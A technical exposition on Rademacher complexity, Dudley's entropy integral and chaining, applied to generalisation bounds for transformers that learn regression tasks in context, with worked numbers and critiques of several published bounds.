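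To apply the finite-class bound to a transformer class, take an $\varepsilon$-cover in the distance on the sample and let $\hat f$ be the member of the cover nearest to $f$. Then

$$\frac1T\sum_t\xi_tf(P^{(t)})=\frac1T\sum_t\xi_t\big(f-\hat f\big)(P^{(t)})+\frac1T\sum_t\xi_t\hat f(P^{(t)}).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the first sum is at most $\varepsilon$, whatever the signs. The second involves only the $N(\varepsilon)$ functions in the cover. This gives the *single-resolution bound*:

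$$\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}(\mathcal F)\le\varepsilon+a\sqrt{\frac{2\log N(\varepsilon)}{T}}\qquad\text{for every }\varepsilon>0.$$

A small $\varepsilon$ makes the first term small and the second large. For clipped linear attention with $T=32$ million, the best choice is near $\varepsilon=0.0007$, and the complexity is at most 0.018. The bound on the gap is eight times that, about 0.15, which is slightly worse than the 0.13 from the direct calculation with worst-case norms. With 10,000 tasks the gap bound is about 7, which is vacuous because the loss cannot exceed 4.

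The single-resolution bound is also looser than necessary in its dependence on $T$. For a class with $p$ parameters it is of order $\sqrt{p\log T/T}$, and Rakhlin shows that the factor $\log T$ is avoidable. The loss is much worse for the norm-based entropy, where $\log N(\varepsilon)$ is of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. The bound then behaves like $\varepsilon+1/(\varepsilon\sqrt T)$, and its smallest value is of order $T^{-1/4}$. For 32 million tasks $T^{-1/4}$ is about 1/75, whereas the direct calculation for linear attention gave $T^{-1/2}$, about 1/5,700. The class is the same in both cases, so the gap comes from the method, which applies the entropy at the finest tolerance to functions of full size $a$. Chaining uses covers at many resolutions and recovers nearly all of the difference.

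## The Dudley entropy integral

Using a single fine cover gives a looser bound than necessary, because a coarse cover with few members already approximates most of each function, and only small corrections need finer covers. *Chaining* splits each function into a coarse part and a series of shrinking corrections, and bounds each piece separately. The sum of these bounds is at most an integral of the square root of the metric entropy over all resolutions, called the *Dudley entropy integral*.

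### Chaining

Let $a$ now be the largest root-mean-square value of any function in $\mathcal F$ on the $T$ training prompts. The finite-class bound still holds with this smaller $a$, because its proof uses only the sum of squared values on the sample.

Take tolerances that halve at each level, $\varepsilon_j = 2^{-j}a$. For each $j\ge1$, choose a smallest $\varepsilon_j$-cover in the distance on the sample, and let $f_j$ be its member nearest to $f$. At level zero, let $f_0$ be the zero function, which lies within $a$ of every $f$. Then for any last level $J$,

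$$f = (f - f_J) + \sum_{j=1}^{J}(f_j - f_{j-1}),$$

since everything between $f_J$ and $f_0=0$ cancels. The differences $f_j - f_{j-1}$ are the links of the chain.

As in the single-resolution bound, the remainder $f-f_J$ contributes at most $\varepsilon_J$ to the Rademacher complexity. For the links, two facts matter:

- Each link is small. Both $f_j$ and $f_{j-1}$ are close to $f$, so their distance is at most $\varepsilon_j+\varepsilon_{j-1}=3\varepsilon_j$.
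- There are few of them. A link is a pair of cover members, so level $j$ has at most $N(\varepsilon_j)N(\varepsilon_{j-1})\le N(\varepsilon_j)^2$ links, even if $\mathcal F$ is infinite.

The finite-class bound therefore gives, for level $j$,

$$3\varepsilon_j\sqrt{\frac{2\log N(\varepsilon_j)^2}{T}} = 6\,\varepsilon_j\sqrt{\frac{\log N(\varepsilon_j)}{T}}.$$

To turn the sum over levels into an integral, write $\varepsilon_j = 2(\varepsilon_j-\varepsilon_{j+1})$. Each term becomes $12/\sqrt T$ times the area of a rectangle that stands on the interval from $\varepsilon_{j+1}$ to $\varepsilon_j$ and has height $\sqrt{\log N(\varepsilon_j)}$. Covering numbers never increase with the tolerance, so the rectangle lies below the curve $\sqrt{\log N(u)}$. Adding the levels and letting $J$ grow without limit gives

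$$\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}(\mathcal F)\le\frac{12}{\sqrt T}\int_0^{a}\sqrt{\log N(u)}\,du.$$

The first rectangle ends at $\varepsilon_1=a/2$, so the proof only needs the integral up to $a/2$. The usual statement has $a$.

### Stopping the chain early

For some classes the integral diverges at zero. The remedy is to stop at a finite level and keep the remainder. Given $\alpha>0$, *Note on Refined Dudley Integral Covering Number Bound* stops at the last $\varepsilon_J$ above $2\alpha$. Then $\varepsilon_J\le4\alpha$ and $\varepsilon_{J+1}\ge\alpha$, which gives the truncated form

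$$\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}(\mathcal F)\le\inf_{\alpha>0}\left(4\alpha+\frac{12}{\sqrt T}\int_\alpha^{a}\sqrt{\log N(u)}\,du\right).$$

Some papers have $2\alpha$ in place of $4\alpha$. The same proof gives $2\alpha$ if we shift the sequence of tolerances to include $\alpha$, because the remainder is then exactly $2\alpha$.

Other constants vary too. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, proved an untruncated version in Lean with $12\sqrt2$ instead of 12. Their theorem covers every sub-Gaussian process, meaning a family of random variables whose differences have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with scale set by the distance between their indices. Its stated conditions include integrability and continuous sample paths, which textbooks often omit. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University have a factor of 16, with a remark that it can be improved. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Kolmogorov's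 chaining method. Dudley's entropy integral* has $2^{9/2}$, about 23, in a bound that holds with high probability for all functions at once and is tighter for functions closer to zero.

### Three kinds of entropy

How the bound depends on $T$ comes down to how fast the entropy grows as the tolerance shrinks. Set $a=1$ for simplicity.

**Entropy $p\log(1/u)$.** This is the behaviour of a class with $p$ parameters. Substituting $u=e^{-y^2}$ gives

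$$\int_0^1\sqrt{\log(1/u)}\,du=\int_0^\infty 2y^2e^{-y^2}\,dy=\frac{\sqrt\pi}{2}\approx0.886,$$

so the Rademacher complexity is at most $10.6\sqrt{p/T}$. Kakade, in *Dudley's Theorem and Packing Numbers*, compares this with a single cover at $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt T$, which gives about $\sqrt{p\log T/T}$. Chaining removes the logarithm of $T$ because the links shrink by half at each level while the root of the entropy barely grows. The coarse levels account for most of the sum, and adding finer ones costs almost nothing.

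For a real network, the covering number is closer to $(C/u)^p$, where $C$ depends on the Lipschitz constant and the size of the weights. Since $\sqrt{\log C+\log(1/u)}\le\sqrt{\log C}+\sqrt{\log(1/u)}$, the integral is at most $\sqrt p\,(\sqrt{\log C}+0.886)$, which still depends on $\log C$.

**Entropy $A/u^2$.** This is the norm-based estimate for linear classes, with $A$ of order $(rm)^2$ up to logarithms. Level $j$ now contributes

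$$6\,\varepsilon_j\sqrt{\frac{A}{\varepsilon_j^2\,T}}=6\sqrt{\frac AT},$$

which is the same at every level. An endless chain has an infinite sum, and the integral diverges because $\int du/u$ does. With truncation the bound is $4\alpha+12\sqrt{A/T}\,\log(1/\alpha)$. The best choice is $\alpha=3\sqrt{A/T}$, and it gives

$$12\sqrt{\frac AT}\left(1+\log\frac{\sqrt T}{3\sqrt A}\right).$$

The logarithm essentially counts levels. When $T$ is 32 million, about 12 halvings take the tolerance from 1 to $1/\sqrt T$. Ignoring constants and $A$, the rate is then $\log(\sqrt T)/\sqrt T$, or about 1/650. A single cover gave 1/75 and the direct calculation for linear attention gave 1/5,700, so chaining closes most of the gap but leaves a logarithmic factor.

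**Entropy $A/u^q$ with $q>2$.** Lipschitz functions on a $q$-dimensional cube behave like this. The contributions now grow from level to level, and the finest one dominates. The truncated bound is at most

$$4\alpha+\frac{24}{q-2}\sqrt{\frac AT}\;\alpha^{1-q/2}.$$

Choosing $\alpha=(A/T)^{1/q}$ makes both terms of order $(A/T)^{1/q}$, which decreases more slowly than $1/\sqrt T$. With $q=4$, halving the bound requires 16 times as many tasks.

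For $q$ below 2 the integral converges and the rate is $1/\sqrt T$ again. Kakade's example is the class of non-decreasing functions with values in $[-1,1]$. We can describe such a function to within $u$ by recording which of the $T$ sample points it rises past each of about $1/u$ heights at. There are at most $T^{1/u}$ such descriptions, so the entropy is about $(\log T)/u$. A single cover gives a rate of $(\log T/T)^{1/3}$, while chaining gives $\sqrt{\log T/T}$.

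| Entropy | Best single cover | Chaining |
|---|---|---|
| $p\log(1/u)$ | $\sqrt{p\log T/T}$ | $\sqrt{p/T}$ |
| $A/u$ | $T^{-1/3}$ | $T^{-1/2}$ |
| $A/u^2$ | $T^{-1/4}$ | $T^{-1/2}\log T$ |
| $A/u^4$ | $T^{-1/6}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ |

(The last three rows show only the dependence on $T$.)

### When a single cover gives the smaller number

The table compares orders of growth and leaves out constants, which matter a lot at realistic sizes. Take a class with $N(u)=(1/u)^{100}$, so $p=100$, and let $T=10{,}000$ and $a=1$. Dudley's integral gives

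$$12\cdot0.886\cdot\sqrt{\frac{100}{10{,}000}}\approx1.06.$$

This is vacuous, since no class with $a=1$ can have a Rademacher complexity above 1. A single cover at $\varepsilon=0.05$ gives

$$0.05+\sqrt{\frac{2\cdot100\cdot\log20}{10{,}000}}\approx0.29.$$

Ending the integral at $a/2$ only lowers the first figure to 0.75.

Chaining still gives a better rate as $T$ grows. The best tolerance for a single cover is roughly $\sqrt{p/T}$, so its entropy grows like $\frac p2\log(T/p)$, and all of that entropy applies to functions of full size. A chain reaches the same resolution by adding links that are tiny. But this improves the bound only by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log T}$, which must offset a constant of 12. In this example the textbook integral does not beat the best single cover until $T$ is around $10^{48}$.

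That number says more about the textbook proof than about chaining. Most of the excess comes from the coarse levels, where the proof pays for pairs of cover members and for links of size $3\varepsilon_j$. A better plan is to begin the chain at a fairly fine cover. Let $f_0$ be the nearest member of a cover at tolerance 0.03 instead of the zero function. The finite-class bound for $f_0$ is $\sqrt{2p\log(1/0.03)/T}\approx2.65\sqrt{p/T}$, and all the later links together add

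$$12\sqrt{\frac pT}\int_0^{0.015}\sqrt{\log(1/u)}\,du\approx0.41\sqrt{\frac pT}.$$

The total is about $3.06\sqrt{p/T}$, still with no logarithm of $T$. At 10,000 tasks this is 0.31, slightly worse than the single-cover bound. It becomes the better bound at about 20,000 tasks, and at a million tasks it is 0.031, compared with 0.037 for the single cover. So chaining helps only modestly for classes with a fixed number of parameters. It helps far more when the entropy is a power of $1/u$, because it then improves the exponent.

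### Origin, and where the integral is loose

Richard Dudley published the entropy integral in 1967 as a bound on Gaussian processes, which are families of jointly Gaussian random variables. He credited Volker Strassen with the link between entropy and continuity, and later pointed out that V. N. Sudakov had stated and proved the result first. Chaining is older still, and *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024* (2024) traces it to Kolmogorov.

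According to the same article, Dudley's bound is not always sharp, even for sets as ordinary as ellipsoids. Linear attention is one such exception. Its output is linear in $\Gamma$, and a linear map turns a ball into an ellipsoid, so the values that the class $\|\Gamma\|_F\le r$ can take on $T$ prompts form an ellipsoid in $T$-dimensional space.

Let an ellipsoid have semi-axes $b_1\ge b_2\ge\dots$, and use independent standard Gaussian variables $g_k$ in place of random signs. The maximum of $\sum_k g_kx_k$ over the ellipsoid is $\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2g_k^2}$, whose expectation is at most $\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}$. Van Handel (2015), in *Chaining, Interpolation, and Convexity*, uses known entropy estimates to show that Dudley's bound is of order $\sum_k b_k/\sqrt k$. If $b_k=1/(\sqrt k\log(k+1))$, the expected maximum stays bounded however many axes there are, while Dudley's bound grows without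 limit. The growth is only like the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of axes, so the example is mainly of theoretical interest.

Dudley's bound is looser for other sets. Van Handel takes the $m$ coordinate vectors in $m$ dimensions, shifts them all slightly in one direction, and forms the convex hull of the shifted points and their negatives. The true value is of order $\sqrt{\log m}$, but Dudley's bound is of order $(\log m)^{3/2}$. *Generic chaining and the l1-penalty* (2012) similarly finds an unnecessary logarithmic factor for linear functions whose coefficients have a bounded sum of absolute values, assuming that the paper's entropy estimate is tight.

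The loss comes from treating the levels separately. Up to constants, Dudley's bound is the first of these two expressions, where $\mathcal F_k$ is a set of fewer than $2^{2^k}$ functions and $\mathrm{dist}$ is the distance to its nearest member:

$$\sum_{k\ge0}2^{k/2}\,\sup_{f}\,\mathrm{dist}(f,\mathcal F_k)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sup_{f}\,\sum_{k\ge0}2^{k/2}\,\mathrm{dist}(f,\mathcal F_k).$$

The second expression can be smaller than the first because it uses the same function at every level, while the first can use a different worst-case function at each. Minimised over all choices of the sets $\mathcal F_k$, the second expression is the *generic chaining* bound. Michel Talagrand proved that for Gaussian processes this bound equals the expected largest value up to universal constants. The upper bound also holds for random signs.

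Generic chaining is hard to use in practice because it requires constructing nearly optimal sets $\mathcal F_k$ at all levels together. For convex classes, van Handel instead replaces the full class at each level with a thinner subset and then uses ordinary covers. This gives the right answer for ellipsoids but no improvement for the shifted vectors unless the shift is very small. No formula based only on the covering numbers of the full class can be exact in general because, as van Handel notes, two sets can have comparable covering numbers even though a Gaussian process behaves very differently on them.

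### The integral in in-context learning proofs

Shen and colleagues use the truncated form with tasks as the sample. They assume that predictions and true function values lie in $[-R,R]$, and compare the trained transformer $\hat f$ with a fixed transformer $\tilde f$ that they construct by hand. With $R(f)$ and $\hat R(f)$ measured against noiseless query labels, Shen and colleagues prove

$$\mathbb E\big[R(\hat f)-\hat R(\hat f)\big]+\mathbb E\big[\hat R(\tilde f)-R(\tilde f)\big]\le4\inf_{\alpha>0}\left(2\alpha+\frac{12}{\sqrt T}\int_\alpha^{4R^2}\sqrt{\log N_\infty(u)}\,du\right).$$

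Here $N_\infty(u)$ is the covering number of the loss class in the worst-case distance. The upper limit of the integral is $4R^2$ because squared errors cannot exceed it. The number of examples $n$ can enter the bound only through the covering number. The factor 4 comes from applying symmetrisation twice, with a factor of 2 each time. The second application is unnecessary because $\tilde f$ does not depend on the sample, which makes the second expectation on the left zero. A factor of 2 would therefore be enough.

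A direct cover of the loss class replaces the contraction lemma. Squared loss is $4R$-Lipschitz on this range, so a cover of the transformer class at tolerance $u/(4R)$ gives a cover of the loss class at tolerance $u$. The covering number under the worst-case distance does not depend on the prompts, so the same calculation applies to every sample.

The next step is to insert a covering number of the form $(C/u)^p$. *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* sets $\alpha=1/\sqrt T$ and obtains

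$$\mathbb E\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}|R(f)-\hat R(f)|=O\left(\sqrt{\frac{p\,\log(C\sqrt T)}{T}}\right).$$

*Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (2025) truncates at the same point, but its bound again contains the logarithm of $T$, so a single cover would have given the same order. Bounding the integrand everywhere by its largest value, at $u=\alpha$, produces this logarithm, whereas evaluating the integral would leave only $\log C$. *Impact of Positional Encoding* (2025), another analysis of in-context regression, also introduces an avoidable logarithm. It evaluates the main part of the integral over a class of diameter $\Delta$ as $\Delta\sqrt\pi/2$, then replaces this with the looser $\Delta\sqrt{\log(1/\Delta)}$.

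For deep networks this makes little difference, because $\log C$ is already much larger than $\log\sqrt T$. In the nonlinear-regression bound, $C$ contains a factor of $10^{72}$ for a two-layer transformer of width 10 with one feedforward layer per block. The logarithm of that factor is about 166, while $\log\sqrt T$ for 32 million tasks is 8.6.

*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) keeps the benefit of chaining for models that write out intermediate steps before an answer. It uses one random sign per training sequence rather than one per token. With $T$ sequences, evaluating the integral down to zero gives a bound of order $\sqrt{p\,(1+\log(1+C))/T}$, and the integration adds no logarithm of $T$.

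All of these bounds rely on tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. For task distributions with only finitely many moments, *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) integrates a small power of the covering number instead of the square root of its logarithm. With squared loss, applying the integral only to functions near the best one can give rates faster than $1/\sqrt T$.

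## Bounds from the number of parameters: depth, width and heads

The constant $C$ in a covering number of the form $(C/u)^p$ depends mostly on how far a small change in the weights can move the transformer's output. We can calculate this by following the change through one attention layer and then through the layers above it. The result grows exponentially with depth, but only its logarithm appears in the entropy.

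### A small change in one attention layer

With softmax, small changes in the scores produce only small changes in the attention weights:

$$\|\mathrm{softmax}(a)-\mathrm{softmax}(b)\|_1\le 2\,\|a-b\|_\infty .$$

The left side adds up the changes in all the attention weights, and the right side involves only the largest change in any single score. For the proof, move the scores from $b$ to $a$ along a straight line and write $v=a-b$. If the attention weights at some moment are $\alpha_i$, then $\alpha_i$ changes at the rate $\alpha_i(v_i-\bar v)$, where $\bar v=\sum_s\alpha_s v_s$. Each $|v_i-\bar v|$ is at most $2\|v\|_\infty$ and the $\alpha_i$ sum to one, so the total rate of change is at most $2\|v\|_\infty$. (The constant can be 1, because the weighted average of $|v_i-\bar v|$ is at most the standard deviation of the $v_i$, which is at most $\|v\|_\infty$.)

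The bound does not depend on the number of tokens. If no attention score changes by more than 0.01, the attention weights change by at most 0.02 in total, whether the prompt has ten tokens or ten thousand.

Suppose one head has matrices $Q_a$, $K_a$ and $V_a$ with operator norm at most $r$, meaning that none of them stretches a vector by more than a factor of $r$. Suppose also that every token has length at most $\rho$, and that each matrix changes by at most $\eta$ in operator norm.

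- Queries and keys have length at most $r\rho$ and move by at most $\rho\eta$, so each score changes by at most $2r\rho^2\eta$.
- By the softmax inequality, the attention weights of any one token change by at most $4r\rho^2\eta$ in total.
- These weights multiply vectors of length at most $r\rho$, which moves the output by at most $4r^2\rho^3\eta$. The change in $V_a$ adds at most $\rho\eta$.

If we instead fix the matrices and move every token by at most $\eta$, then by the same steps the output changes by at most $(1+r+4r^3\rho^2)\,\eta$. The 1 comes from the skip connection, which adds the old token to the new one.

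Bai and colleagues do this calculation for their ReLU attention. ReLU never enlarges a difference, and dividing by the sequence length again keeps the number of tokens out of the result. They measure a layer's weights by adding three things: the largest norm of any query or key matrix, the norms of all the value matrices, and the norms of the two feedforward matrices. If this sum is at most $r$, a full layer has two constants,

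$$S=r\rho\,(1+r\rho^2+r^3\rho^2),\qquad G=(1+r^2)(1+r^3\rho^2).$$

Changing the layer's weights by $\eta$ moves its output by at most $S\eta$, and changing its input tokens by $\eta$ moves its output by at most $G\eta$. The number of heads appears in neither constant, because the norm already adds up the value matrices of all heads.

### Through $L$ layers

To compare two transformers with weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$, replace the layers one at a time, starting from the bottom. Each replacement changes one layer's weights and therefore moves that layer's output by at most $S\|\theta-\theta'\|$. The difference then passes through the $L-\ell$ layers above, and each of them multiplies it by at most $G$. Adding up the $L$ replacements gives

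$$\|f_\theta(P)-f_{\theta'}(P)\|\le K\,\|\theta-\theta'\|,\qquad K=L\,G^{L-1}S .$$

This only works if the same $\rho$ bounds the tokens at every layer. Bai and colleagues ensure this by *clipping*, which shrinks any token longer than $\rho$ to length $\rho$ after each layer. Clipping never moves two vectors further apart, so $S$ and $G$ stay valid.

Without clipping, their bound would be much worse. A ReLU attention layer can turn tokens of length $\rho$ into tokens of length $\rho+r^3\rho^3$. The length can therefore roughly cube at each layer, so over 12 layers its logarithm can grow by a factor of $3^{12}$, or about 531,000. Softmax attention takes averages, so each layer multiplies the length by at most a constant. But $G$ depends on $\rho$ and grows with it, so the logarithm of the product of the $G$ values over $L$ layers would still be of order $L^2$. With clipping, $\log K$ is proportional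 to $L$. The restriction is mild, since $\rho$ can be large enough that clipping never affects the network of interest.

With $r=2$, $\rho=10$ and 12 layers, $K$ is about $10^{45}$. This is far too large to be a realistic estimate of how a network responds to a change in its weights, but its natural logarithm is only 104. Doubling the depth to 24 layers gives $\log K\approx204$. Raising $r$ from 2 to 20 at 12 layers gives about 237, which increases the final bound by a factor of roughly 1.5. A network with much smaller weights therefore gets only a slightly better guarantee. Norm-based covers are the usual way to address this.

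### The theorem of Bai and colleagues

The theorem concerns the empirical risk minimiser over all transformers with $L$ layers, $H$ heads per layer, embedding width $D$, feedforward hidden width $D'$ and weight norm at most $r$. Labels lie in $[-B_y,B_y]$, and a final clipping step restricts the prediction to the same interval. The loss is half the squared error. Each of the $T$ training prompts comes from its own task.

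The proof counts the weights first. Each head has three $D\times D$ matrices, and each feedforward network has two matrices with $DD'$ entries, so

$$p=L\,(3HD^2+2DD').$$

The next step is a cover of the weights. The loss has slope at most $2B_y$ in the prediction, so moving the weights by $B_y/(2K)$ changes the loss by at most $B_y^2$ on any prompt. By the volume argument, which works for any norm, a cover at this radius has entropy at most $p\log(1+4rK/B_y)$. Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound then controls the deviation between population and empirical risk at every centre of the cover, up to an error of order

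$$B_y^2\sqrt{\frac{p\log(1+4rK/B_y)+\log(1/\delta)}{T}} .$$

Chaining inside each small ball adds only a term of order $B_y^2\sqrt{p/T}$, up to the same confidence term. As before, the result has no logarithm of $T$ because the chain starts at a fine cover.

Finally, $K$ is exponential in $L$, so the logarithm is of order $L\iota$, where $\iota$ is the logarithm of 2 plus the largest of $r$, $\rho$ and $B_y$. The excess risk is at most twice the largest deviation. With probability at least $1-\delta$, therefore,

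$$R(\hat f)-\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}R(f)=O\!\left(B_y^2\sqrt{\frac{L^2(HD^2+DD')\,\iota+\log(1/\delta)}{T}}\right).$$

| Factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| $B_y^2$ | the largest size of the squared loss |
| first power of $L$ | the number of layers that have weights |
| $HD^2$ | the query, key and value matrices |
| $DD'$ | the feedforward matrices |
| second power of $L$ | the logarithm of $K$ |
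| $\iota$ | the size of the weights and tokens in one layer |
| $1/\sqrt T$ | averaging over independent prompts |

The number of examples per prompt, $n$, does not appear in the table because the attention calculation does not depend on the number of tokens, and each prompt counts as one sample however long it is.

The factor $H$ arises partly because Bai and colleagues give every head full $D\times D$ matrices. Practical transformers usually divide the width among the heads. All heads together then have about $4D^2$ weights per layer, including an output matrix, and adding heads at fixed width doesn't increase this number.

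### How many prompts this requires

Take 12 layers, 8 heads, width 64 and no feedforward network, with $B_y=1$. Then $L^2HD^2$ is about 4.7 million. With every constant and logarithm set to one, a gap of 0.1 requires

$$T=\frac{4.7\times10^6}{0.1^2}\approx4.7\times10^8$$

prompts. Doubling the depth or the width multiplies this by four, and doubling the number of heads multiplies it by two.

The three matrices per head contribute a constant factor of 3, and Bai and colleagues' estimate of the logarithm, $20L\iota$, contributes a factor of 20. These constants alone raise the figure to about $2.8\times10^{10}$.

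Counting the possible settings of 32-bit weights is cruder but gives a better bound. The architecture above has 1.18 million weights, so the logarithm of the count is about 26 million. The finite-class bound from Hoeffding's inequality has no hidden constants and gives a gap of 0.1 at about 5.2 billion prompts. It also grows only linearly in $L$. Each weight adds 22 to the logarithm of the count, whereas in the 12-layer example with $r=2$ each weight added more than 104 to the entropy of the cover. The second power of $L$ in the covering bound therefore comes from the worst-case Lipschitz constant, and there is no reason to think that deep networks need that many more prompts. However, the cover applies to real-valued weights and doesn't depend on the number format.

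Neither method explains the experiments of Garg and colleagues. Counting weight settings gave a vacuous bound for their model. For the covering argument, with constants again set to one, $\sqrt{Lp/T}$ is about 1.9, which is close to the theorem's upper limit of 2 on the loss when $B_y=1$.

### Pretraining a transformer to do linear regression

Bai and colleagues turn this bound on the excess risk into a bound on the error itself by constructing a transformer that does least squares in context and noting that the best transformer in the class is at least as good.

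In the construction, each attention layer performs one step of gradient descent on the prompt's examples. The gradient depends on the residual $\langle v,x_k\rangle-y_k$ for every example, where $v$ is the current estimate, and ReLU attention can compute it exactly because any number $t$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$. Three heads per layer are enough. The number of steps depends on the *condition number* $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' covariance matrix. Each step reduces the squared distance to the solution by a factor of at least $e^{1/\kappa}$, so the construction needs on the order of $\kappa\log(\kappa n/\sigma)$ layers.

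The token width is proportional to $d$ and the weight norm is of order $\sqrt{\kappa d}$. Inserting these sizes into the general theorem gives, up to logarithms and the confidence term,

$$\text{excess risk}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{\kappa^2d^2}{T}}+\frac{d\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The comparison here is with the best linear predictor for each task, and the labels don't have to follow a linear model exactly. The first term is the pretraining error, and the second is the usual error of least squares with $n$ examples.

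The two terms are equal when $\kappa d/\sqrt T=d\sigma^2/n$, that is, when

$$T=\frac{\kappa^2n^2}{\sigma^4}.$$

The July 2023 version of the paper states a weaker condition, that $T$ be at least of order $\kappa^2n/\sigma^2$, but this doesn't follow from the displayed bound. At $T=\kappa^2n/\sigma^2$ the pretraining term is $d\sigma/\sqrt n$, which is $\sqrt n/\sigma$ times the in-context term. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with $\kappa=\sigma=1$ and $n=40$, the stated condition requires 40 tasks and the displayed bound requires 1,600.

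Longer prompts make the requirement stricter because they lower the in-context error that the pretraining error has to match. Less noise also makes it stricter, and for noiseless tasks no finite $T$ balances the terms.

The construction proves that a good transformer exists, but it is probably a poor model of the transformers that training produces. For standard Gaussian inputs with $d=20$ and $n=40$, the true covariance has $\kappa=1$, but random-matrix theory gives a ratio of around 34 for the 40 inputs in a typical prompt. Gradient descent then needs about 470 layers to reduce the initial error a thousandfold, whereas the model of Garg and colleagues was very accurate on such prompts with 12 layers.

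Bai and colleagues apply the same method to other families of tasks. In the table, $s$ is the number of nonzero coefficients in a sparse task, $\beta$ is the largest norm of its coefficient vector divided by $\sigma$, and $k$ is the number of possible noise levels, which lie between $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$. The layer counts and pretraining terms omit logarithmic factors.

| Tasks | Layers | Heads | Pretraining term | In-context term |
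|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | $\kappa$ | 3 | $\kappa d/\sqrt T$ | $d\sigma^2/n$ |
| Sparse linear regression | $\beta^2(1+d/n)$ | 2 | $\beta^2d(1+d/n)/\sqrt T$ | $\sigma^2s\log d/n$ |
| Linear regression, $k$ noise levels | $1/\sigma_{\min}^2$ | order $k$ | $k^{3/2}d/(\sigma_{\min}^2\sqrt T)$ | $\frac{\sigma_{\max}^2}{\sigma_{\min}^{2/3}}(\log k/n)^{1/3}$ |

In the sparse case, $s\log d$ replaces $d$ in the in-context term, which makes it much smaller, but the pretraining term is still proportional to $d$. Sparsity therefore reduces the number of examples needed in the prompt but not the amount of pretraining data.

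For logistic regression, the gradient involves the logistic function, which a sum of ReLUs can only approximate, and the construction uses up to about $d^3n$ heads per layer. The general theorem then gives a pretraining term of order $\sqrt{d^5n/T}$, again up to logarithms. This term does depend on $n$, through the size of the architecture, so longer prompts make it larger.

### A softmax cover with explicit constants

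The theorem of Bai and colleagues is for ReLU attention, so it doesn't strictly apply to standard transformers, which use softmax. Shi and Liao (2026), in *Learning Theory of Transformers*, construct a cover for softmax attention with explicit constants. They study ordinary regression, where the network reads a single input vector rather than a prompt of examples, but the covering argument is of the same kind.

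Their network has two layers, and every weight has absolute value at most $M\ge1$. For tolerances up to 1, the worst-case metric entropy is at most

$$p\,\log\!\left(\frac{1{,}224{,}256\;(\text{sequence length})^4\,D^{22}\,M^{26}}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The large powers build up step by step. If no weight changes by more than $\eta$, no entry of the first attention layer's output changes by more than

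$$114\,(\text{sequence length})\,D^6M^6\,\eta .$$

The softmax inequality itself does not depend on the sequence length. The factor in this first step comes from the architecture, whose first layer has two more heads than there are tokens. The later layers raise $M^6$ to $M^{26}$.

For width 10, 100 tokens, $M=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the logarithm is about 148. The network has about 11,000 weights, so the entropy bound is about 1.6 million. With softmax, as with ReLU, the entropy bound is the number of parameters times a logarithm in the low hundreds.

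Shi and Liao get a faster rate from their cover than Bai and colleagues do. With $N$ training examples, their estimation error is of order $p\log(\cdot)/N$ instead of the square root of that ratio. They use a bound designed for squared loss, in which the random fluctuations shrink as the predictor approaches the true regression function. The same argument should work with whole prompts as samples and bounded labels. It would replace $\kappa d/\sqrt T$ by $\kappa^2d^2/T$, and the terms would then balance at $T=\kappa^2dn/\sigma^2$, which differs from the condition in the 2023 text by only a factor of $d$.

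### A trainable positional encoding

Attention without position information treats the prompt as an unordered set. A *positional encoding* marks each token's position, for instance by adding a separate vector at each position. The order of the examples in a regression prompt is irrelevant, so a trainable encoding adds parameters but no useful information. *Impact of Positional Encoding* tries to calculate how much this hurts generalisation for a transformer with one softmax layer and one head, on noiseless linear tasks with Gaussian inputs.

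The parameter cover involves the matrix that embeds the inputs and the combined query-key matrix, with $p=dD+D^2$ entries by the paper's count. If the allowed weights form a set of diameter $\Delta$, the entropy is at most $p\log(3\Delta/u)$, and Dudley's integral gives a Rademacher complexity of order $K\Delta\sqrt{p/T}$. So far this is the standard parameter count. The unusual step is the claim that $\Delta$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, which leads to a bound without positional encoding of order

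$$K\sqrt{\frac{p}{Tn}}$$

up to a logarithm and constants.

The proof samples $T$ prompts, each with its own task, and uses one random sign per prompt. The bound still looks like one for $Tn$ independent samples because the paper restricts the weights. On a given prompt, the transformer's predictions are close to those of a linear function of the query, whose coefficients form the effective vector. The paper considers only weights whose effective vector fits the prompt's examples to within a fixed total squared error. With more examples, fewer vectors fit that well, and the set of allowed vectors has a diameter of order $1/\sqrt n$. The paper then assumes that the map from weights to effective vectors is *inverse Lipschitz*, meaning that weights that produce nearby effective vectors must themselves be close.

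It is hard to see how this assumption could hold.

The paper's experiments use width 1,024 and $d=5$, so the map goes from about 1.05 million weights to 5 numbers. A continuous map from a solid region of a high-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one always sends some different points to the same point, which an inverse Lipschitz map never does. The paper's justification shows only the weaker result that one can choose a suitable weight setting for each effective vector so that the weights are a Lipschitz function of the vector. It does not cover the other weight settings with the same vector.

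It is also unclear which prompt should define the restriction, because a transformer has one set of weights for all $T$ prompts, but the allowed set depends on the examples in a single prompt. The decay with context length therefore holds only for a restricted set of weights. Without the restriction, $\Delta$ is a constant and the formula is again of order $K\sqrt{p/T}$.

The paper assumes that the trainable encoding changes the effective vector by at most a constant $c$. The extra functions are then $x_{\text{query}}\mapsto\langle u,x_{\text{query}}\rangle$ with $\|u\|\le c$. The calculation used earlier for linear attention bounds their Rademacher complexity by about $c\sqrt{d/T}$, because a Gaussian query has length about $\sqrt d$. This term doesn't fall with $n$, so it would dominate the bound for long prompts.

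The calculation treats the change $u$ as the same for every prompt, although the effective vector depends on the prompt's examples. It also drops a nonlinear remainder that the paper bounds only by a constant, so the remainder need not shrink as $T$ grows. Even a correct bound of this form would not prove that positional encoding enlarges the generalisation gap, as the paper concludes, because the bound can be larger while the gap is unchanged.

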